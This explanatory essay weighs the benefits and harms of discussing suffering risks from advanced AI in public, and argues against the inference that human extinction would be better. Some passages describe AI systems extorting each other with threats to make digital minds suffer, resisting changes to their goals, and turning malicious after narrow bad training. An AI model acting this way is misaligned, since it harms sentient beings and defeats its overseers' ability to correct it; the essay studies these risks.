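# Talking about suffering risks in public: benefits, harms, and the effect of wording and channel

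## What suffering risks are and why discussing them in public is disputed

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk that the future will contain suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. Many of the scenarios involve advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The people who study s-risks come largely from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. They disagree about whether to explain the subject to the general public. Some expect public explanation to bring in researchers and support for precautions, while others fear it could do more harm than good.

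### Definition and relation to extinction

The usual definition of suffering risks, or s-risks, comes from David Althaus and Lukas Gloor's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016), which describes them as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". "Significant" here means large relative to the total expected future suffering, which is calculated by weighting the suffering in each possible future by its probability. The total excludes suffering that nobody on Earth could influence.

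Other definitions set different thresholds. In *S-risks* (2017), a talk for newcomers published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Max Daniel defines suffering risks as risks of severe suffering that is cosmic in scope and far exceeds the total in Earth's history. Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018) requires several orders of magnitude more suffering than exists now, so today's factory farming, which kills about 70 billion land animals a year, does not qualify.

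What a speaker can truthfully tell an audience about the likelihood of s-risks depends on how the term is defined, as the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours points out in its profile *'S-risks'*. It thinks vastly more suffering than Earth has seen so far is quite possible, because the future may hold so many more individuals. But people who talk about s-risks often mean outcomes worse than human extinction, which it guesses are much less likely than extinction.

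An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in 2002 to cover outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Althaus and Gloor objected that this definition groups an empty future with a future full of misery, and that in practice people often used "existential risk" to mean only extinction.

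Daniel separated the two by comparing risks on two axes borrowed from Bostrom, scope and severity. Scope is how many individuals an event affects: one person, a region, everyone alive, or everyone alive plus all future generations. Severity is how bad the event is for each of them. A fatal car crash is severe but narrow in scope. Torture for the rest of one's life with no chance of escape is just as narrow but arguably more severe. Extinction ranks high on both axes, since it affects all future generations and removes everything of value from them. S-risks rank even higher, because their scope can extend beyond humans and their descendants to all sentient life in the universe, and they add a great deal that is bad besides removing what is good.

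On this map s-risks look like a subclass of existential risks, and Daniel introduced them that way, but the classification doesn't fit every case. Althaus and Gloor imagine a future with 10^35 happy individuals in which some event creates 10^25 unhappy ones, or one for every ten billion happy ones. They count this as an s-risk but not an existential risk, because the suffering is astronomical but humanity has lost hardly any of its potential.

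The distinction matters in practice because work against one kind of risk can leave the other unchanged or make it worse. Disaster shelters may help humanity survive, but they do little to change the kind of future the survivors build. In Daniel's toy example, a guarantee that a superintelligent AI would shut itself down after a thousand years would hardly help against extinction, but would rule out suffering that the AI might otherwise sustain for far longer. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, gives such trade-offs as one reason to assess extinction and astronomical suffering together.

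Daniel also warned that even if s-risks are the worst risks, preventing them is not necessarily the best thing to do. That also depends on how probable they are, whether anyone can do something about them, and how many people are already trying.

### How an s-risk could come about

Baumann sorts the scenarios by mechanism. In an incidental s-risk, suffering is a by-product of pursuing some other goal. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* gives the example of a future civilisation that tries to predict how other civilisations might behave by running detailed simulations of how life evolves on different worlds. If the simulations are faithful enough, the simulated organisms may be able to feel, and generations of them would then go through hunger, injury and predation. Nobody wants this suffering, but the civilisation leaves it in because removing it would take effort and make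 the simulation less accurate.

In an agential s-risk, an agent causes suffering on purpose. For example, a sadistic dictator could use advanced technology to make his rule permanent and harm far more people than earlier tyrants, who could hurt only those within their reach and only while they lived. DiGiovanni cites research in which sadism correlates with psychopathy, narcissism and a talent for manipulation, which suggests that sadistic people may be unusually good at getting power.

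Conflict between AI systems is a less familiar route to s-risks. Suppose two systems with incompatible goals control large resources and bargain over them, and one was built by people who care about the suffering of digital minds. The other system could then threaten to create such minds and make them suffer. If the two sides misjudge what the other will accept, bargaining can fail and the threat may be carried out, even though a compromise would have left both sides better off. DiGiovanni takes this possibility seriously on the grounds that the known causes of war between rational human parties would also apply to rational machines. Daniel treated conflict as a separate route because neither side needs to value suffering for its own sake. Baumann and DiGiovanni classify it as an agential s-risk because one side creates the suffering deliberately.

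Baumann also describes natural s-risks, in which suffering occurs without any powerful agent, for example if wild animals lived and suffered on a great many planets. He finds these less worrying than the other categories because there is no sign of life elsewhere. He calls all his examples informed guesses and suspects that the scenarios anyone can now describe may be only a small fraction of the real ones. That is why he sketches many of them briefly. A single scenario described at length tends to stick in the mind and be mistaken for the typical case.

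### Why AI figures in most scenarios

Two possible technologies are central to these stories. One is artificial sentience, meaning machines or programs that can feel. Philosophers dispute whether this is possible, though Daniel holds that most current theories of mind allow it in principle. If it is possible, sentient programs could exist in enormous numbers, and the first of them might be unable to tell anyone they were suffering.

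The other is AI far more capable than people. DiGiovanni points out that software can be copied, so copies of one system can do its work at a scale no human workforce could match. A sufficiently advanced system might also pursue one goal very consistently, and controlling more resources, including those beyond Earth, helps with almost any large goal. It would also have a reason to protect its goal from later change, because a system with a different goal would do less to achieve the current one. The first system to outcompete its rivals could therefore set the direction of the future for a very long time. People alive today might have some influence over how that begins but very little over what follows.

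Alignment, which means making AI do what its designers intend, would remove some of these dangers but not all. An aligned system would still be dangerous in the hands of a cruel ruler, and a training process that almost succeeds might produce something worse than one that fails outright. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, but a system trained to reduce suffering would work to increase it if an error reversed the sign of its goal. DiGiovanni mentions a harmless case from 2019, in which a bug led an OpenAI language model to maximise outputs that people had rated poorly.

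Writers disagree about how likely s-risks are, partly because they define the term differently. Daniel argued that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, because they require only technology that people worried about AI already expect. DiGiovanni thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than extinction, and 80,000 Hours holds a similar view. Althaus and Gloor add that s-risks could come about in many separate ways, which can be fairly probable together even if each is improbable. All of these are judgements about events without precedent.

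### Longtermism and suffering-focused ethics

Longtermism is one of two philosophical positions that often accompany concern about s-risks. It holds that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. It combines a moral claim, that future beings matter and may vastly outnumber those alive now, with a factual claim, that people today can predictably help them. Critics mostly attack the factual claim, arguing that the effects of an action over thousands of years may be impossible to foresee. DiGiovanni replies that people need not foresee them all if some near-term event, such as the arrival of very powerful AI, settles the conditions for a long time afterwards. He concedes that it may still be very hard to tell which conditions are dangerous.

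Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give preventing suffering special priority over creating happiness. The strictest hold that no amount of happiness can make up for certain kinds of extreme suffering. Milder versions hold that happiness can compensate for suffering, but only in large amounts. A related view, the Asymmetry, holds that creating a miserable life is bad, whereas creating a happy one is at best neutral.

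Althaus and Gloor express the milder versions as an exchange rate, the amount of happiness that a person thinks is needed to outweigh a given amount of suffering. On their account, preventing extinction is good in expectation only if

expected future happiness ÷ expected future suffering > the person's exchange rate.

Two people who agree on every fact about the future, and expect a thousand units of happiness for every unit of suffering, can still disagree about whether to welcome humanity's survival. On these grounds, someone who thinks ten units of happiness outweigh one of suffering should welcome it, while someone who thinks it takes ten thousand should not. Althaus and Gloor report that some prominent effective altruists privately put the ratio of happiness to suffering at a million to one. They think this is far too high, but weighing the two equally, they too expect more happiness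 than suffering. They therefore recommend improving the quality of the future and cooperating with those who work to secure its existence. In *Risks of astronomical future suffering*, Tomasik (2011), whom they credit with essentially coining the term "s-risk", likewise wanted to reduce such risks without opposing other people's hopes of settling space.

A person can care about s-risks without holding a suffering-focused view. Almost every moral theory counts suffering as bad when other things are equal, so a classical utilitarian, who weighs happiness and suffering equally, also has a reason to prevent astronomical amounts of it. Someone unsure which theory is right may favour preventing extreme suffering because the theories agree that it is bad but disagree about what makes a future good. One more person may also achieve a lot on a problem that few people work on. Caring about s-risks does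 not require pessimism either. Baumann (2017) writes that it is enough to think a terrible outcome has a non-negligible chance of happening, and that one may also think a utopia quite possible.

Readers whose ethics don't focus on suffering need not accept that s-risks should take priority. If the worst outcomes are very improbable and a good future would be very good, a classical utilitarian may well prioritise preventing extinction over preventing s-risks. Some philosophers also argue that moral uncertainty favours survival above all, because humanity can only find out what matters if it survives.

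### The organisations

80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on reducing s-risks, and two organisations do much of the public writing.

The older one began in July 2013 with volunteers and became known as the Foundational Research Institute. It was a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity that also coordinated effective altruists in the German-speaking countries until 2018. In March 2020 the institute took the name Center on Long-Term Risk, and the group stopped using the foundation's name as a brand. According to the center's *Transparency* page, it moved its operations to an independent British charity at the end of 2021, and the foundation ceased operations in 2025. The center now researches malevolent "personas" in language models and ways to keep AI systems out of catastrophic conflict, according to its *Summer Update 2026*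 (2026).

The staff considered over 600 ideas for the new name and left "suffering" out of it, keeping the word for the tagline and the mission statement. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) explained that academics and others outside effective altruism tended to associate the word with direct charity or activism on present-day causes. This was based on feedback and the staff's own experience, so it is a useful observation about particular audiences but does not measure the views of the public at large.

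The second organisation is the Center for Reducing Suffering, which Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded in 2020, according to its EA Forum entry. It works on suffering-focused ethics as well as s-risks, and its books and essays are free. The Center on Long-Term Risk also publishes a good deal, but its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) notes that much of its research on when and how to intervene safely remains non-public.

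### What the dispute is about

Few people in the field propose either total silence or publishing everything. Baumann's introduction recommends raising awareness as a simple and potentially very effective measure, but urges caution a few lines later. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *About us* page warns that efforts to reduce suffering could cause more harm than they prevent. In 2019, people in the field wrote communication guidelines.

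A recurring worry in these texts is that public discussion could be net negative, meaning it would do more expected harm than good compared with not publishing. Because the harm is an expected one, a small chance of a very large harm can make a text net negative even if it helps nearly all its readers. A text can also be well worth publishing even though it upsets some people. The comparison is with a world where this particular text doesn't appear but the older essays are still online and other people go on writing, so only the difference a new article makes counts for or against it.

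Whether talking about s-risks in public does more good than harm therefore depends on the content, the wording, the channel and the audience. A discussion might cover why future societies could neglect digital minds, or it might describe in detail how one AI could extort another. Either might be worded soberly or luridly, and might reach AI researchers at a closed workshop or teenagers through a short video.

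The two sides of this dispute can be close, as an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum shows. The post *ASI Already Knows About Torture* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) argues that the benefits of open discussion far outweigh the risk of giving a future AI ideas. A critic replied that it was unclear whether more openness would help or hurt, and favored keeping roughly the present level of caution, with "a little more on some axes and a little less on others". Neither side had data on how audiences respond, and such data are scarce throughout this debate.

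The proposed benefits are more researchers and money for a tiny field, wider support for precautions in AI development, more concern for animals and possible digital minds, and outside criticism of ideas that few people have examined. The gravest proposed harms are that some listeners will conclude that human extinction would be better, and that describing a threat could help someone make it. Critics also fear distress among readers, lasting ridicule of the whole subject, a backlash from people with other values, and simplified retellings that omit all the qualifications.

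## What public explanation can achieve

Explaining s-risks in public can do good only by changing what people do. Someone has to come across the explanation, understand it, take it seriously, and then change something, such as a career, a donation or a research question, in a way that makes a terrible future less likely.

An article can be worthwhile even if very few readers act on it, because the field is tiny. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 people read an article, ten of them take a course and one of those ten becomes a researcher. That reader would add more than 2% to a field of fewer than 50 people. It is much harder to say whether the extra work lowers the risk. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2025* (2025) warns that many intuitive ways of reducing s-risks backfire, so an enthusiastic newcomer could make things worse. 80,000 Hours thinks it is particularly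 important to understand the area well before trying to achieve anything substantive in it.

### Recruiting researchers and donors

Public writing has changed at least a few minds. In 2017 someone posted an introduction to s-risks on a forum whose members had discussed AI risk for years, and one of them called it the most important thing he had read there in a long time. He still believed that s-risks were much less likely than extinction, but no longer thought this was a reason to ignore them. Another member said that similar arguments had appeared before, but in such technical language that he probably wouldn't have read them. These readers were hardly typical members of the public, though, and their comments don't show whether anyone acted on what they read.

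The Center on Long-Term Risk's training programmes show a little of what happens next. According to its *Annual report and financial statements* (2024), 23 people took part in its introductory fellowship, a six-week online series of readings and discussions, in early 2024. That summer ten fellows joined the staff for two months, each with a research project and a mentor. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, the summer fellowship drew a record number of applications in 2025, but the center took only four people so that it could mentor them well and keep its standards high. It then hired one of the four, Daniel Tan. In 2026 it took eight fellows.

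In 2025, the center had more interested people than it was willing to train. More publicity would have increased the number of applicants but not the number of people working in the field, unless it had also attracted better-suited applicants or money for more mentors.

Recruits also don't always stay. Tan has been on sabbatical with another organisation's alignment team since May 2026, and the Center on Long-Term Risk says the move may become permanent. Mia Taylor, the center's interim research director, left in August 2025, largely because she did not share its suffering-focused ethics. The center credits its team with substantial progress on two new agendas during the six months she ran its research. People who don't hold suffering-focused views can evidently contribute, but they may have stronger reasons to leave.

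Public explanation may also help organisations raise money. A funding shortfall forced the Center on Long-Term Risk to plan a much smaller budget for 2023 than for 2022, and it set out to raise $400,000 for its 2026 plans. In 2024 about 92% of its donation income came as grants, although some of that may have been individual gifts that a Swiss partner collected and passed on. It lists Macroscopic Ventures, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its institutional funders. An organisation funded mainly by grants may gain more from convincing one grant-maker than from convincing hundreds of small donors. The Center for Reducing Suffering depends much more on reaching individuals, who provide all its funding, according to its *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025). It sought $200,000 from them to expand research and outreach in 2026.

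### Getting s-risks considered in AI safety and policy

The people who build AI decide which failures to test for and which to guard against first. Althaus and Gloor argue that avoiding the worst outcomes may require much less control than creating a very good future, so they recommend starting with the failures that would cause the most suffering. This approach, which they call worst-case AI safety, includes studying how AI systems interact and preventing mistakes in their design or operation from having extremely bad results. Public explanation could persuade people who already work on AI safety to take such failures into account.

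Althaus and Gloor also suggest why these people might not do so unprompted. Most of us underestimate the chance of bad events, and thinking regularly about vast suffering is demoralising. People find it easier to work for their own survival and their family's. They also tend to underestimate risks that, like s-risks, could come about in many separate ways. The studies Althaus and Gloor cite here concern optimism and probability judgements in general, so they don't show how much explaining s-risks would correct these underestimates.

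The center's best-documented influence on AI companies came through a technical finding. Its researchers contributed to the original paper on emergent misalignment, which showed that a language model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can become malicious in other situations. OpenAI and Anthropic both did follow-up work. The center studies malicious AI because such AI could cause suffering on purpose, but a company can take the finding seriously without accepting or even hearing that argument.

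The center has also drafted proposals for AI companies about safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how AI systems bargain that should leave no party worse off than it would have been without the change, even if the bargaining fails. Outsiders at a February 2026 workshop on the drafts told the center to do more conceptual groundwork and to test models for plainly bad behaviour. It revised its plans and published a new research agenda in April. A small group of knowledgeable people thus supplied the outside criticism that supporters of public discussion hope for. It is not yet clear whether companies will adopt any of the proposals.

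Some organisations think that AI safety needs a mass audience. The Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, calls public awareness the field's "single biggest bottleneck" in *Social & Community Manager* (2026), an advertisement for someone to run its social media. This is an employer's opinion, and it concerns AI safety as a whole rather than s-risks in particular. Voters who have never heard of s-risks could still demand stricter rules for AI, and some of those rules might reduce s-risks.

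### Building concern for beings that people may overlook

Public attitudes matter more directly when the aim is to protect animals or digital minds. A few engineers can change a training method, but how a society treats beings that can't speak for themselves depends on what many people care about. 80,000 Hours describes humanity as almost completely insensitive to the welfare of nonhuman animals, and Althaus and Gloor expect unusual or very small minds to evoke little empathy. If people came to care about digital minds before such minds existed in large numbers, customers, employees and lawmakers would object to companies that used them carelessly. Many people could object because of values they already hold, without understanding machine learning.

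However, the concern would have to last, and humans would have to keep enough control over AI for their values to shape what happens. The effect on the distant future is therefore very uncertain, even if a campaign visibly changes opinion today.

In 2024 the Center for Reducing Suffering gave out 250 copies of Baumann's book *Avoiding the Worst* at an effective altruism conference in London and more than 100 books at a Nordic one. It says it distributed thousands of books in all, in print and online. Nobody knows how many people read them or thought differently afterwards, and the conference copies went to people who already had some interest in effective altruism.

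Much of the work on digital minds still consists of building a research field. Rethink Priorities (2025), a research organisation, reports that New York University hosted a workshop on its behalf with experts from AI labs, universities and nonprofits, to inform a planned model of digital consciousness. PRISM's *Field Building & Ops Coordinator*, a job notice with an April 2026 deadline, advertised for a part-time organiser to help shape the field and do outreach. Involving researchers early makes sense, because campaigners can't tell people which machines might be able to suffer until someone has a defensible way of judging it.

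### The lottery argument

Many of the people who might take up work on s-risks already try to prevent human extinction. For these readers, Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets, where each ticket is a possible future. A few tickets bring something close to utopia, others bring great happiness along with serious suffering, and some bring suffering on an unprecedented scale. Making survival more likely buys more tickets but doesn't necessarily change what they bring. Reducing s-risks removes some of the worst tickets and so improves the average one.

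Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and extinction counts as zero. If humanity survives, it draws one of these 100 tickets:

| Kind of future | Tickets | Happiness on each | Suffering on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 10 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Mixed | 80 | 25 | 25 |
| Terrible | 10 | 0 | 300 |

The average ticket holds 120 units of happiness and 50 of suffering. Someone who weighs the two equally values it at 120 − 50 = 70. Someone who thinks it takes three units of happiness to outweigh one of suffering values it at 120 − (3 × 50) = −30.

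If the chance of survival rises by one percentage point, the person who weighs happiness and suffering equally gains 1% of 70, or 0.7, while the person who gives suffering triple weight loses 0.3. If the chance of survival instead stays at 80% and one terrible ticket becomes a mixed one, the average ticket has 0.25 more happiness and 2.75 less suffering. Its value rises by 3 for the first person and by 8.5 for the second. Multiplying by the 80% chance of drawing a ticket at all gives gains of 2.4 and 6.8.

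Both people thus have reason to improve the tickets, although they disagree about whether to buy more.

In this example, the mixed futures are by far the most common, and someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally gives them a value of zero. The positive average comes entirely from the ten very good tickets. Althaus and Gloor think most of the expected happiness in the real future may also come from a few unlikely scenarios, so a typical future could be much worse than the average.

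The philosopher Richard Pettigrew observes in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022) that an attempt to secure a long and happy future may make it long but not happy, and so also raises the chance of a long and miserable one. But some work improves both the odds of survival and the future that follows. Althaus and Gloor mention efforts to make the world more stable, which could do both.

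Even an optimist would want terrible futures to be less likely, so this argument is useful for explaining s-risks. People can also work on the quality of the future without using the term s-risk. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) describes research on what it would take to reach a near-best future, including whether liberal democracy would be enough. Taylor joined Forethought after leaving the Center on Long-Term Risk.

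### Sceptical estimates of the benefit

The example assumes that terrible futures are fairly common and that preventing them is as easy as preventing extinction, and sceptics doubt both. 80,000 Hours gives a low estimate for outcomes worse than extinction and suggests that powerful actors might have strong incentives to avoid them, since most agents seek happiness and avoid suffering. But it also sees reasons for concern, including the history of slavery and factory farming and the wider range of things advanced technology would make possible. It recommends working on s-risks only sometimes, partly because it knows of fewer good opportunities in that area than in its top priority areas.

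Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave rough estimates for both doubts in the 2017 forum discussion. He guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less likely than existential risks, and that the available ways of reducing them directly were perhaps 10 times less effective. If both guesses are right, an s-risk would have to be about 1,000 times as bad as an existential catastrophe for direct work on each to be equally valuable.

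Christiano accepted that anyone who thought s-risks were a million times worse should focus on them. He doubted that ratio, partly because he saw a good chance that a future civilisation could create happiness as efficiently as suffering. The best direct measure he could think of was making civilisation less vulnerable to extortion, which he considered less urgent than alignment. He made these quick guesses in a comment years before the center's current work on language models.

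Either discount can change the result of the lottery example. Suppose the effort that raises the chance of survival by one percentage point can turn only a tenth of a terrible ticket into a mixed one. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally then gains 0.24 from reducing s-risks and 0.7 from preventing extinction, and should prefer preventing extinction. Someone who gives suffering triple weight still gains 0.68 from reducing s-risks. If instead only one ticket in a thousand were terrible, eliminating that risk would gain the first person just 0.24, unless the terrible futures were also far worse than the table assumes.

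One could go further and ignore very small probabilities altogether, but the Center for Reducing Suffering points out in an essay that any cut-off, whether one in a million or one in a trillion, seems somewhat arbitrary. Christiano's guess wouldn't give such a small probability anyway. If the chance of an existential catastrophe were 10%, a risk 100 times smaller would still be one in a thousand.

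His lower estimate of effectiveness applied to the measures available at the time, and there may have been few good ones because so few people had looked for them. Althaus and Gloor expect a neglected problem to have some easy improvements left to find. If they are right, explaining s-risks to people who could do the research may be more valuable than the sceptical estimates imply. Alarming a large audience that can't do anything useful about the problem would still do little good.

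### Whether only specialists matter

If most of the useful work depends on a small number of experts, the general public may not need to hear about s-risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk's strategy gives this objection some support. Its *2025 Plans* state that many promising technical measures depend on the AI safety community, the leading AI companies and AI Safety Institutes, which are government bodies that study and test advanced AI. The center's main focus for the year was building expertise and working relationships with these groups. It also wanted to become known as a leader in one area of research likely to matter for s-risks. Its accounts for 2024 describe sharing work with "target audiences" through the online forums of research communities, and sending internal documents to selected outside researchers.

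The Center on Long-Term Risk's published finances don't show how much it spends on reaching newcomers. Its *2025 Budget* totals £1,496,017, including £721,104 for salaries and £153,031 for computing and crowd workers, but has no line for outreach or community building. Scholarships account for £2,379, and conferences appear twice at £3,571 each. Some of the salaries presumably pay for career calls and the summer fellowship, so the real sum is larger than these small items suggest. The 2024 accounts report total spending of £2,355,759, also without a breakdown by programme. That year's *Budget* set aside £92,000 for events, but these serve existing researchers as well as newcomers.

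The change is clearer in staffing. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open Position*, an old and undated job notice, advertised for a third full member of its community-building team. By late 2024 that work was shrinking, and in 2025 the center gave its broader community activities low priority. For 2026 it planned to hire one coordinator to focus on people connected to AI labs, on a related research community and on finding promising researchers. The center attributes the cuts to staff departures, expiring contracts and changes in leadership and strategy, so the cuts are not evidence that it considers recruitment a waste of money.

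Its 2026 update suggests the opposite. A shortage of people was slowing the work on safe Pareto improvements, so the center announced a four-week online course for August that would take five to seven hours a week. Applicants needed no expertise or previous contact with the center, which planned to use the course to see who might be suited to a job. It also mentored 15 people in an outside programme and began taking on affiliates to pursue their own research.

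The main reply to the objection is that specialists and funders come from a wider public, and they must hear about s-risks somewhere before deciding to work on the problem or fund that work. An employee at an AI lab who has never come across the idea can't suggest it to colleagues. If the center only spoke to people it already knew, it would also miss people who have the right skills but no connection to it.

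This wider public is still fairly narrow. The center wanted people for its course who were interested in AI conflict or related subjects, and it listed mathematics, economics, computer science and formal philosophy among the useful backgrounds. Such people can find a clear article or an open course without a campaign aimed at everyone. The case for mass publicity is stronger when the goal is to protect animals or digital minds, because that depends partly on changing ordinary people's attitudes.

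## How a warning about suffering can be heard as an argument for extinction

In the lottery example, the person who gives suffering triple weight loses 0.3 when humanity's chance of survival rises by one percentage point, so they must gain 0.3 when it falls by one point. Someone who notices this may conclude that human extinction would be better than survival, as some viewers of a 2024 video about s-risks did. A very few might then ask whether someone should cause extinction.

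The extinction inference is the step from "the future may contain terrible suffering" to "human extinction would be better." It depends on several claims that most writing about s-risks does not make.

### The steps of the inference

The first three claims in this table are needed to conclude that extinction would be better. The other two are needed to conclude that someone should cause it.

| Claim | Who supplies it |
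|---|---|
| The future may contain suffering on an astronomical scale. | S-risk writers assert it. |
| The future as a whole will probably be worse than no future. | Some s-risk writers accept it because of their values, and others reject it. |
| Human extinction would prevent the suffering. | The reader usually adds it. S-risk writers often dispute it. |
| There is no better way to prevent the suffering. | The reader adds it. Work on s-risks assumes the opposite. |
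| Anyone who thinks an outcome better may bring it about, whatever other people want. | The reader adds it. Leading s-risk organisations reject it. |

It is easy to slide from the first claim to the second, but as Baumann pointed out, concern about s-risks doesn't require pessimism. *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* (Vollmer, Torges and colleagues, 2019) states that most researchers focused on reducing suffering expect, on empirical grounds, that the long-term future will be very positive. According to the guidelines, the best case for working on s-risks rests on fairly strong moral assumptions or on the neglect of the problem.

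But those moral assumptions can lead to the second claim by themselves. On the strictest suffering-focused view, a future with a trillion happy lives and a few unbearable ones is worse than an empty one. An s-risk writer who holds this view can't tell readers who hear a case for extinction that they have simply misunderstood, and has to answer them at a later step in the argument.

The last claim is mistaken because judging an outcome to be better is not the same as having permission to cause it. In a well-known example, a doctor could kill one patient and use her organs to save five others. One can agree that five survivors are better than one and still think that the doctor must not kill her.

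### The world destruction argument

Long before anyone wrote about s-risks, philosophers argued that a duty to prevent suffering could require ending the world, and they meant this as an objection to such a duty. Karl Popper had suggested that utilitarians should aim for the least avoidable suffering for all instead of the greatest happiness of the greatest number. In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), R. N. Smart replied by imagining a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Using it would be certain to reduce suffering, because everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying of natural causes. If reducing suffering is the only duty, the ruler is obliged to use the weapon. Smart thought that doing so would be plainly wicked and concluded that the theory was unconvincing.

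Popper had a partial defence, because he also wanted people to tolerate the tolerant and to resist tyranny, and a ruler who blew up the world would violate both principles. Smart answered that these principles matter because breaking them leads to misery in the long run. That reason does not apply to a "benevolent world-exploder", who would leave no one alive to suffer.

According to Knutsson's *The world destruction argument* (2019), the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised the objection three years before Smart did, against his own view that no good can counterbalance some evils. Other philosophers have repeated it since, and Toby Ord wrote in 2013 that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the world, even by violent means. Knutsson thinks such wording portrays negative utilitarians as dangerous fanatics. Readers who know this literature may therefore associate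 concern about suffering with world destruction before they hear anything about s-risks.

Smart wanted readers to reject the theory because its conclusion is wicked. Someone who takes the warning as an argument for extinction follows much the same reasoning but keeps the theory and accepts the conclusion.

Knutsson mainly argues that traditional, or classical, utilitarianism faces objections at least as persuasive. If the future will contain more suffering than happiness, traditional utilitarianism also implies that it would be right to kill everyone painlessly. Even if the future will be good, the theory can favour killing everyone to replace them with beings who have more total well-being.

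Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity's future would hold 100 units of happiness and 50 of suffering, while its replacements' future would hold 300 and 200. A traditional utilitarian should approve of killing humanity to replace it, because happiness minus suffering would rise from 50 to 100, but a negative utilitarian should condemn it, because there would be four times as much suffering.

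Knutsson considers three replies utilitarians give to objections of this kind. They can argue that the killing would be less objectionable than it sounds, that it is unlikely to have the best results in real life, or that people produce better results by cultivating a firm disposition against killing than by calculating case by case. He finds that none works better for traditional utilitarianism than for the negative version.

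Knutsson also finds killing to prevent harm easier to defend than killing to make room for happier beings. A traditional utilitarian can reply that forgoing all that happiness would be a greater evil. Knutsson gives no weight to happiness because he denies that anyone's well-being ever rises above neutral, so their original disagreement remains.

Johan Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, grants that many common objections to it have counterparts against traditional utilitarianism and so have "little force" in a comparison of the two, as the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* notes. He offers new counterexamples that he thinks have no such counterparts, and the reply tries to supply them. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, changes the theory instead, basing negative utilitarianism on needs rather than pleasure and pain,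 partly to avoid a duty to end all sentient life.

The parallel doesn't make killing everyone any more acceptable, since two theories can share a fault. But it does mean that people who don't hold suffering-focused views can also draw the extinction inference. A reader who weighs happiness and suffering equally can reach the same conclusion if an article convinces them that the future will be mostly misery. A writer can therefore encourage the inference with gloomy predictions as well as moral arguments.

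### The NNT model

Most people who think the future looks bleak do nothing violent about it. Vollmer and colleagues tried to say which of them might, and described a combination of three beliefs that they called NNT:

- Negative future: on its present course, civilisation will probably produce more that is bad than good.
- Naive consequentialist unilateralism: one should always maximise expected value as one sees it, even against common-sense rules and the values of nearly everyone else.
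- Taking ideas seriously: one should take one's explicit beliefs and goals literally and look for creative and unconventional ways to act on them.

Vollmer and colleagues worried most about people who combine three traits: pessimism about the future, disregard for other people's wishes, and a tendency to take abstract arguments literally. People with only some of these traits normally have other views that restrain or redirect them. A pessimist who respects other people's wishes may campaign for safer AI or do nothing. A pessimist who doesn't take abstract arguments literally will probably carry on with ordinary life. Someone who takes ideas very seriously but expects a good future may give away half their income. An optimist who ignores everyone else's values can do great damage, but has no reason to want humanity gone. Someone with all three traits has a reason to want humanity gone, no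 principle against acting alone, and a habit of following arguments to their conclusions. The researchers stress that even this person need not do any harm, since that also depends on other beliefs.

A text could matter even if it affects only one of the three traits. In an invented audience of 100,000, 20% expect a negative future, 1% are naive unilateralists and 5% take ideas seriously in this sense. If the traits are independent, about ten people have all three. A persuasive article that doubled the number of pessimists would raise this to 20, even if it said nothing in favour of violence. An article that halved the number of unilateralists would lower it to five. Real audiences are unlikely to be so evenly mixed. Long essays about the far future probably attract people who take ideas seriously, which would make the starting number higher.

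Vollmer and colleagues already discouraged unilateralism, and they did not want to discourage taking ideas seriously in general because they regard it as central to effective altruism. The remaining factor was pessimism, which their own work might spread directly or indirectly. They therefore advised authors to argue less for a negative view of the future, and this advice became the basis of the guidelines.

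The model rests on reasoning about people, and its authors cite no survey of how common the three beliefs are and no study of whether people who hold all three behave worse than people who hold two. In 2019 they knew of no specific instance of what they called wrongful aggression. They also had other motives for restraint, including a wish for better relations with effective altruists who want humanity to survive and flourish.

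### Why the conclusion does not follow

One reply accepts the pessimist's values but argues that improving the future does more good than making extinction more likely. In the lottery example, the person who gives suffering triple weight gains 0.3 if the chance of survival falls by one percentage point, but 6.8 if one terrible ticket becomes a mixed one. Once four of the ten terrible tickets have become mixed, the average ticket is worth +4 to that person instead of −30, so survival is now better than extinction by that person's values. Even for someone who counts only suffering, improving one ticket removes 2.2 units, while lowering the chance of survival by a point removes 0.5.

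If improving the future were ten times as hard, though, the person who counts only suffering would gain just 0.22 from improving it, less than from the drop in survival. This reply is therefore not enough on its own.

A stronger practical reply is that trying to destroy humanity would probably make suffering worse. Nobody in the real world has a weapon like the one Smart's ruler has, which is certain to work instantly and painlessly. Vollmer and colleagues think any attempt to cause extinction, or otherwise curtail humanity's prospects, would very likely fail or backfire. A failed attempt could leave the world more frightened and violent. If it turned even one mixed ticket into a terrible one, the person who gives suffering triple weight would lose 6.8.

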